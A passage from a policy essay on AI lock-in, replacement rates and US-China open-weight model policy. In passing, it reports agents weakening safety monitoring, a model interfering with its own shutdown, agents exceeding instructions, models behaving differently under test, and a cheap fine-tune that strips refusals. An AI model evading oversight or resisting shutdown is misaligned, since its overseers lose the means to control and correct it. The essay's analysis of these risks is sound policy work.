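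The retailer could move to Alibaba's next version. It would have to retrain with its saved examples, or try to transfer its changes from the old version, and then test the agent again. The effort makes sense only if the new version is harder to hijack. Developers can make models harder to hijack, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 more resistant than the other open-weight models it tested. Another developer's model might be better still, but the retailer might need weeks or months to adapt its toolchain.

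It makes sense for the retailer to limit refunds now and then compare newer models. The law could make the second step harder. If American companies refuse to serve the retailer and Beijing delays the next Chinese release, the retailer may have no better model to switch to. It could still limit refunds, because it controls its own payment system.

### Which flaws outside controls can repair

An agent's owner can limit the consequences of hijacking more easily than those of any other flaw. A hijacked agent may still follow an attacker's instruction, but it can't make a payment or open a file if the owner hasn't given it permission. Limiting permissions also reduces the harm from dangerous capabilities. For example, an agent with no internet connection can't attack a distant company, even if it has the skills to do so.

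Filters can strengthen weak safeguards considerably, as they did in Concordia's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who holds the weights can switch them off. For example, a criminal can download the model behind a retailer's chatbot and run it without the filter that can stop the retailer's customers from misusing it.

Developers can do more about misuse before they release a model. Casper and colleagues discuss research in which developers left dangerous material out of the training data. Removing a whole area of science from the data seems to limit what a model can do more durably than teaching the model to refuse, although one attempt with gpt-oss did not work. Filtering the data can make only future models safer, because people who already have a dangerous model can keep it.

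Poor alignment in a capable agent is the hardest flaw to repair from outside, because the agent can do harm with the permissions it needs for its job. A hospital's scheduling agent must be able to cancel appointments, and the same permission lets it cancel appointments when nobody asked it to. If staff approved every action at one minute each, 10,000 actions a day would take 167 hours, or the full working day of 21 people. Checking one action in 100 would take less than two hours but would miss 99 per cent of rare mistakes.

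Automatic monitoring is cheaper, but a capable agent may find a way around it, as OpenAI's agents did when they weakened the company's safety monitoring. Guardrails reduced but did not eliminate DeepSeek V4 Pro's interference with its own shutdown. A less capable agent would be easier to contain, and its owner would lose less by giving it very few permissions.

Retraining the model may not fully solve the problem either. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a model whose alignment was damaged by training on a narrow set of images. The model then received further, harmless training, which in one example lowered its misalignment score from 95 to 55, repairing only part of the damage. It is also hard to verify a repair if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

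A user with a poorly aligned agent therefore depends on someone producing a better model. That could be the same developer. Nobody has shown that American models are better aligned than Chinese ones, so switching to the other country's models might not help. The fourth premise is strongest for users who have given a capable agent wide permissions and can't get a better model.

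## How long it could last, and which policies would shorten it

The argument's fifth premise is that people could depend on less safe AI for decades. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so any forecast for the 2040s extrapolates from about four years of widespread use. It also matters what would last, because a clinic could replace its model every year and still depend on the same developer, software or country.

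### What might persist

| What persists | How long examples have lasted | What it could keep in place |
|---|---|---|
| A single model | Microsoft retires most hosted models 18 months after launch, but downloaded copies have no end date | That model's faults |
| A model family | Mistral and then Llama led new derivatives for less than two years each | Faults that pass from one version to the next |
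| Interfaces and toolchains | Prompts take weeks or months to redo, but QWERTY is about 150 years old | Habits and software, whichever model runs underneath |
| Purchasing rules | South Korea required approved certificates for 13 years | Whatever the rules approve |
| Loyalty to one country's suppliers | Light-water reactors have dominated for over 50 years | The range of models that buyers consider |

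A single model is unlikely to last for decades in an office, where staff would notice that it had fallen far behind, but it could last that long inside a machine. Some hospital scanners and cash machines ran Windows XP for years after Microsoft stopped supporting it in 2014, because the machines still worked and nobody wanted to retest them. A small open-weight model built into an infusion pump might stay in use as long as the pump.

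Interfaces are more likely to last. Programmers have used SQL, a language for querying databases, since the 1970s, and it has outlasted most database products of that time. But a shared interface usually makes the product underneath easier to replace. For example, the many copies of OpenAI's API format make it easier to switch between language models.

An interface can itself be unsafe. Language models receive their owner's instructions and the documents they read as one stream of text, which is a large part of why attackers can hijack agents. If somebody invents a safer design that separates the two, companies may need to rebuild years of software to use it. This is probably AI's closest parallel to QWERTY lock-in. But American and Chinese models share the weakness, so access politics did not cause it.

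There is little sign so far of lasting loyalty to one country's AI. Developers on OpenRouter adopted Chinese open-weight models within about two years and could leave them just as quickly. Singapore's national programme has built on American and Chinese models at the same time. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) expects a deeper attachment, arguing that wide use of Chinese systems creates structural dependencies that give the Chinese Communist Party leverage and spread security weaknesses even if nobody in Beijing acts.

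Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* similarly concludes that developers are increasingly building AI's standards and architecture on Chinese models, citing more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen. It concedes that downloads do not necessarily lead to products or revenue.

### The survival arithmetic

If an organisation has the same chance *p* of replacing a system every year, the chance that it still has the system after *t* years is (1 − *p*)ᵗ. Small differences in *p* matter a great deal over two decades:

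| Yearly chance of replacement | Still in place after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 40% |

For half of the systems to survive for 20 years, each one's chance of being replaced has to be about 3.4 per cent a year or less. If all 19 South Korean banks in the October count required security programs when the law changed in 2015, they have dropped the requirement faster than that, at about 6.6 per cent a year. At that rate, a quarter would still have it after 20 years. Startups such as Lindy replace their models far more often than banks replace security software.

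An average replacement rate can understate how long an unsafe system will stay in use, because some users replace it much more slowly than others. Suppose that 900 organisations each have a 20 per cent chance of replacing the system each year, and another 100, mostly small clinics and local governments, have a 3 per cent chance. After 20 years, about 10 of the 900 and 54 of the 100 still use it, or 64 in total. If all 1,000 had replaced it at the initial average rate of 18.3 per cent, only about 18 would still use it. Most organisations can therefore have replaced an unsafe system while most of those that needed help to do so are still using it.

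Users can replace their models often and still stay with the same developer's family of models for decades. Suppose half of all users replace their model each year, but 19 out of 20 of them choose the next version from the same developer. Only 2.5 per cent of the remaining users leave the family each year, so about 60 per cent are still with it after 20 years, although hardly any still have the original model.

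Those users are worse off only if the newer versions are also less safe. A family can last for decades even if no single fault in it lasts nearly that long. Suppose the developer has a 20 per cent chance each year of permanently fixing a particular fault, and this doesn't affect who leaves. After 20 years, only about 0.7 per cent of the original users would still have the fault.

The developer might instead fix every fault later than its rivals do. Mahmood testified to the House China committee that China's most advanced AI was about seven months behind America's. That figure is for capability, and nobody has measured a similar lag in alignment. If alignment lagged by the same amount, people who used Chinese models for 20 years would get each safety improvement seven months late, not 20 years late. The delay could still be serious if a dangerous fault appeared during those months.

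The formula treats each decision as independent, but one event can change many of them at once. The president's order removed Claude from the entire Pentagon in about seven months. A serious accident could remove a system from a market just as quickly. A law that approves only one supplier, however, could reduce the yearly chance of replacement to nearly zero.

### The case for decades

The most distinctive reason to expect dependence to last is that AI systems help build their successors. Developers already use models to write code, produce training examples and grade the answers of new models. If a model tends to exceed its instructions and its developer uses it to grade the next one, it may give high marks to the same behaviour. The new model could then learn that behaviour and pass it on when the developer uses it as a grader.

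Some experimental evidence shows that traits can pass between models without anybody noticing. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. Another model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had no visible connection with owls. Harmful behaviour passed between models in the same way, but the effect generally disappeared when the two models did not start from the same base, so it is more of a concern within one model family than between competing developers.

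Faults could also spread through distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee says major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. A model trained on those outputs might pick up some of the American models' good behaviors as well as their faults.

A fault could last for decades by this route only if developers missed it in every generation of models, even with better tests and new training methods. Outsiders would have trouble checking, because they don't know how much of the development work AI does. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

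Using AI to do AI research could also widen the gap between developers if only the leaders speed up. Bot Mutiny reports that METR, an outside evaluator, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. At that pace, even if the gap stayed at seven months, it would represent about twice as much progress as it used to.

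Luong argues that using Chinese AI in factories, robots and research could generate specialised data whose value compounds, giving Chinese developers an advantage that American developers of closed models could not easily copy. The argument is more plausible for robots than for chatbots, because a manufacturer can collect data from its own machines.

Physical infrastructure lasts longer than software. A data centre's building and power supply may last for decades, but its owner will probably replace the chips several times. Remler notes that Z.ai's GLM-5 works with Huawei chips. A government that bought thousands of those chips might be able to run fewer American models until it replaced them. A clinic that uses a hosted model isn't tied to particular chips, because the provider owns the hardware.

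Legal mandates are the most realistic way for lock-in to last 20 years, as the Korean banks show. A health ministry might approve one model for clinics, write its training courses and insurance rules around that model's family, and never find a good time to reconsider the choice. Clinics could then know about a safer model but have no legal way to use it.

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that very advanced AI could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years. Human institutions drift as their members die and their successors reinterpret the rules, but software can be copied exactly, and many copies could check one another for changes. To last that long, the institution would also need enough power to defeat every rival.

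Their argument is about what would be possible, not what today's restrictions will cause. To connect the two, somebody would have to show that the choice of a model now affects which systems later run armies or governments. That is conceivable if a state gives poorly aligned agents more and more authority and then relies on them to choose their replacements. A retailer's choice of chatbot is unlikely to have that effect.

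### The case against

Each new model gives users a reason to reconsider which system they use, and new models have come out several times a year. Coding agents should make switching less work, even if somebody still has to test the result. An advantage in popularity also has to keep growing if a rival is improving faster. Suppose the less safe system's popularity is worth 3 points to a newcomer, and the safer system gains 1 point a year more in quality. Newcomers will turn to the safer system after three years. For the less safe system to keep attracting newcomers for 20 years, its initial advantage would have to be worth 20 points.

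This calculation assumes that the safer system also improves faster at what customers pay for. If the less safe system improves faster at coding, the same competition will draw people to it. Rapid progress is therefore good evidence that any particular product will be replaced, but weaker evidence that its replacement will be safer.

Progress may also slow down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to develop new models more slowly, and OpenAI had temporarily stopped training its strongest ones. Users would have less reason to replace their models during a long slowdown. But developers might use the time to make existing models safer, and a pause of a few months would make almost no difference over 20 years.

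For ordinary companies, the argument against lock-in lasting decades is much stronger than the argument for it. Their yearly chance of replacing a model would have to fall to a few per cent, and there is no sign of that yet. The argument against is weaker for organisations that need official approval to switch or have nobody who can test a replacement.

### What the main policies would do

Most proposals in Washington aim to reduce dependence on China or to keep American companies ahead. Their effects on safety depend on which of the five premises they would make false:

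| Policy | Premise it acts on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Early limits on Chinese models | Adoption becomes costly to reverse | Higher prices, possibly for a system that is no safer |
| Wide access to American models | Legal access steers adoption | Criminals and rival developers get access too |
| Support for American open-weight models | What remains accessible is less safe | Public money, and copies that nobody can recall |
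| Release in tiers by demonstrated safety | What remains accessible is less safe | Delay, and reliance on imperfect tests |
| Portability rules and expiry dates | Adoption is costly to reverse and lasts for decades | Compliance work, and some restrictions may end too soon |

#### Early limits on Chinese models

The chairmen of the two House committees want to act before Chinese AI models become as hard to remove as Huawei's radios. They also cite the Chinese drone maker DJI. Police departments, farmers and power companies were already using its cheap drones when the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025. The chairmen write that in both cases "the warning came early" and the response "came far too late."

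Their November report makes 12 recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, identifying which models companies are running, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit distillation, and setting durable rules with allies. The strictest measures would bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny reports that the bar on federal use would have a narrow waiver process. Airbnb could still use Qwen, a Chinese model, to answer its guests.

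Arthur's model supports acting early, since moving a few users is cheaper than moving many. But the committees' case also depends on Chinese models being less safe, and some of the committees' most alarming evidence is about criminals, who could still use these models if American agencies were barred from doing so. For example, the committees report that somebody could reduce the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open model from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400. They also describe breaches at several South Korean banks this autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

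The chairmen's proposed inventory of AI components would be useful whatever the evidence shows. An agency that knows where it uses Qwen can remove it faster if testers find a serious fault, and the same is true of American models. The government could then restrict only the uses for which it had good evidence. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. By June the department had published only three, each weeks or months after the model came out.

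A ban would be harder to justify if it left agencies with an untested American substitute. Durable rules may also outlast the evidence behind them. CAISI's findings on hijacking changed considerably in the ten months between its tests of DeepSeek's models and its tests of GLM-5.2, so a permanent rule based on the earlier tests would already have been out of date.

#### Wide access to American models

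R Street thinks restrictions determine who can easily use a particular model but don't control the capability itself. Like Graylin and Rosenwasser, it wants foreign customers to be able to rely on American AI. The Just Security article acknowledges that export controls can gain time and that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose real costs. But it predicts that leadership will go to the country whose technology others most want to build on.

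If access affects which AI systems people adopt, legal access to Claude or ChatGPT would help people who can now use only a less safe system. It would help most where people can't use Claude or ChatGPT because of a regional block rather than the price. It would do little for Lindy, which left Claude because of the cost.

A promise of access is also less credible if an official can withdraw it quickly. The government could strengthen the promise by requiring published reasons, a notice period and a right of appeal for any withdrawal, except in real emergencies. These requirements would slow action against a dangerous model. Wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse a model or train a rival on its outputs, so providers would need good monitoring.

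#### Support for American open-weight models

Several American writers want to compete with Chinese open weights by offering better ones. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority because China will otherwise control the global ecosystem. Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute think tank, calls an American ban a mistake and wants the United States and its allies to release new versions on a dependable schedule. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for developers who publish weights.

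Congress has moved more cautiously. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act passed a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026. *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026) explains that the bill would have the Commerce Department identify barriers to using American open models, work with companies to remove them and publish comparisons with models from foreign adversaries. The office mentions no subsidy. Senator Jim Banks went further, asking the White House to devise incentives that would "limit dependence" on Chinese models, according to Reuters' *Republican Senator Urges Trump to Back Open-Weight AI Models Amid Industry Debate* (2026).

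Some public money is already available. The National Science Foundation pledged $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a five-year project at the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for science, according to Jon Peddie Research. That is about $30 million a year. Slashdot reported that Nathan Lambert, who leads a campaign for American open models, estimated in 2025 that access to 10,000 advanced chips would cost at least $100 million. A serious rival to Qwen would therefore need much more money, and need it again for every new generation.

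An American model is not automatically safer than a Chinese one, but the government can set conditions if it pays for the American model. It could require independent tests for hijacking and for agents that exceed their instructions, a register of known derivatives, and several years of security fixes. A clinic might then have a cheap model that somebody is responsible for maintaining, which would be better than just having one from a different country.

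Companies on both sides of this debate have money at stake. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, and Meta, which publishes some of its own, joined dozens of firms in asking policymakers not to restrict open models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, has said that open-weight models could be a security risk and that their use is harder to monitor.

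#### Release in tiers

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, argue in *Beyond the Binary* that developers have options between publishing every model and publishing none. They want developers to open a model only as far as credible evidence shows that they can manage its risks, and not to let ideology, precedent or commercial pressure decide.

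Under such a system, a developer might first give a model to testers, then offer it as a hosted service, and publish the weights only if further tests went well. This would directly improve the models that people can download. It would also allow safe models from any country, unlike a ban on Chinese AI.

The difficulty is the lack of common standards. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If only European and American developers adopted strict tiers, people who wanted open weights would get them from other developers. DeepSeek's new release policy makes cooperation look somewhat more realistic than it did when Özcan and colleagues wrote, but DeepSeek itself decides whether a model is too dangerous to release.

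Tests also take time and miss problems. A three-month delay does little harm to a clinic with a decent alternative, but more harm to one whose current agent is easy to hijack. Testers should therefore compare a new model with what people will use in the meantime, not only with a perfectly safe one.

#### Portability rules and expiry dates

The EU's Data Act and the US purchasing memorandum M-25-22 already contain portability rules. These would make it easier to switch AI systems if they covered test cases, fine-tuning data and the right to run a second model alongside the first. Small public bodies would also need help to use these rights, because an exportable file is of little use to a clinic that has nobody to install it elsewhere.

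An expiry date requires a fresh decision to keep a restriction that would otherwise stay in force until somebody found the time and the votes to repeal it. Congress has considered a time limit for AI law in a bipartisan proposal from June, which would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

A time limit does not guarantee that a restriction will end, however. Testifying in favour of a pause on state AI laws, Thierer cites the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily stopped states from taxing internet access. Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016. That law was popular, and a restriction on foreign AI might be too.

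Adoption may also be a better trigger for a review than a date. In the earlier adoption example, the number of people who joined the less safe system during the ban mattered more than the ban's length. A government could order a review when, say, a tenth of its hospitals have adopted a substitute, or after two years if that comes first. To know how many hospitals had done so, it would need the inventory that the House committees recommend.

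### When dependence may be the lesser harm

Restricting a model can be right even if it leaves some people with a worse one. A government can lift a restriction that turns out to be a mistake, but open-weight models come with "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. They accept that nobody has yet seen catastrophic misuse of an open model, but think that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. If a clinic can replace its worse model within a year or two, relying on it until then may be justified to avoid a release that would help criminals for much longer.

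An invented example shows what this argument depends on. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new open-weight model is dangerous, in which case its copies will cause 20 points of harm a year for ten years. The expected harm from releasing it now is then 20 points. If the developer waits a year, tests will show whether the model is dangerous, but people will depend on a less safe system in the meantime, which will cause 10 points of harm.

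| What others do | Expected harm if released now | Expected harm if held back |
|---|---|---|
| No rival releases a similar model | 20 | 10 |
| A rival releases an equally risky model after six months | 20 | 24 |
| The same, but defenders use the six months to halve the later harm | 20 | 14.5 |

In the second row, holding the model back adds 5 points of dependence and avoids only the first six months of possible misuse, which counts for 1 point. R Street's objection is strongest here. In the third row, the delay is worthwhile again because defenders have used it to repair software that criminals would have attacked.

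Real delays have been about that short. The House committees note that Z.ai's open model came close to Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits only five months after Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release. Anthropic's partners used some of that time to find thousands of vulnerabilities, but those discoveries protect a hospital only after someone installs the fixes.

Released weights can't be recalled, which is a reason to withhold them. That reason is much weaker for a hosted service, which the provider can change or switch off. A hosted service still has some permanent risks, since a rival may train on its outputs and a criminal may keep an exploit it wrote. But in most cases a government could let the clinic use the safer model through its provider while the weights stayed private. The clinic would then depend on a company that could cut it off, so it should keep a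 tested open-weight model as a fallback.
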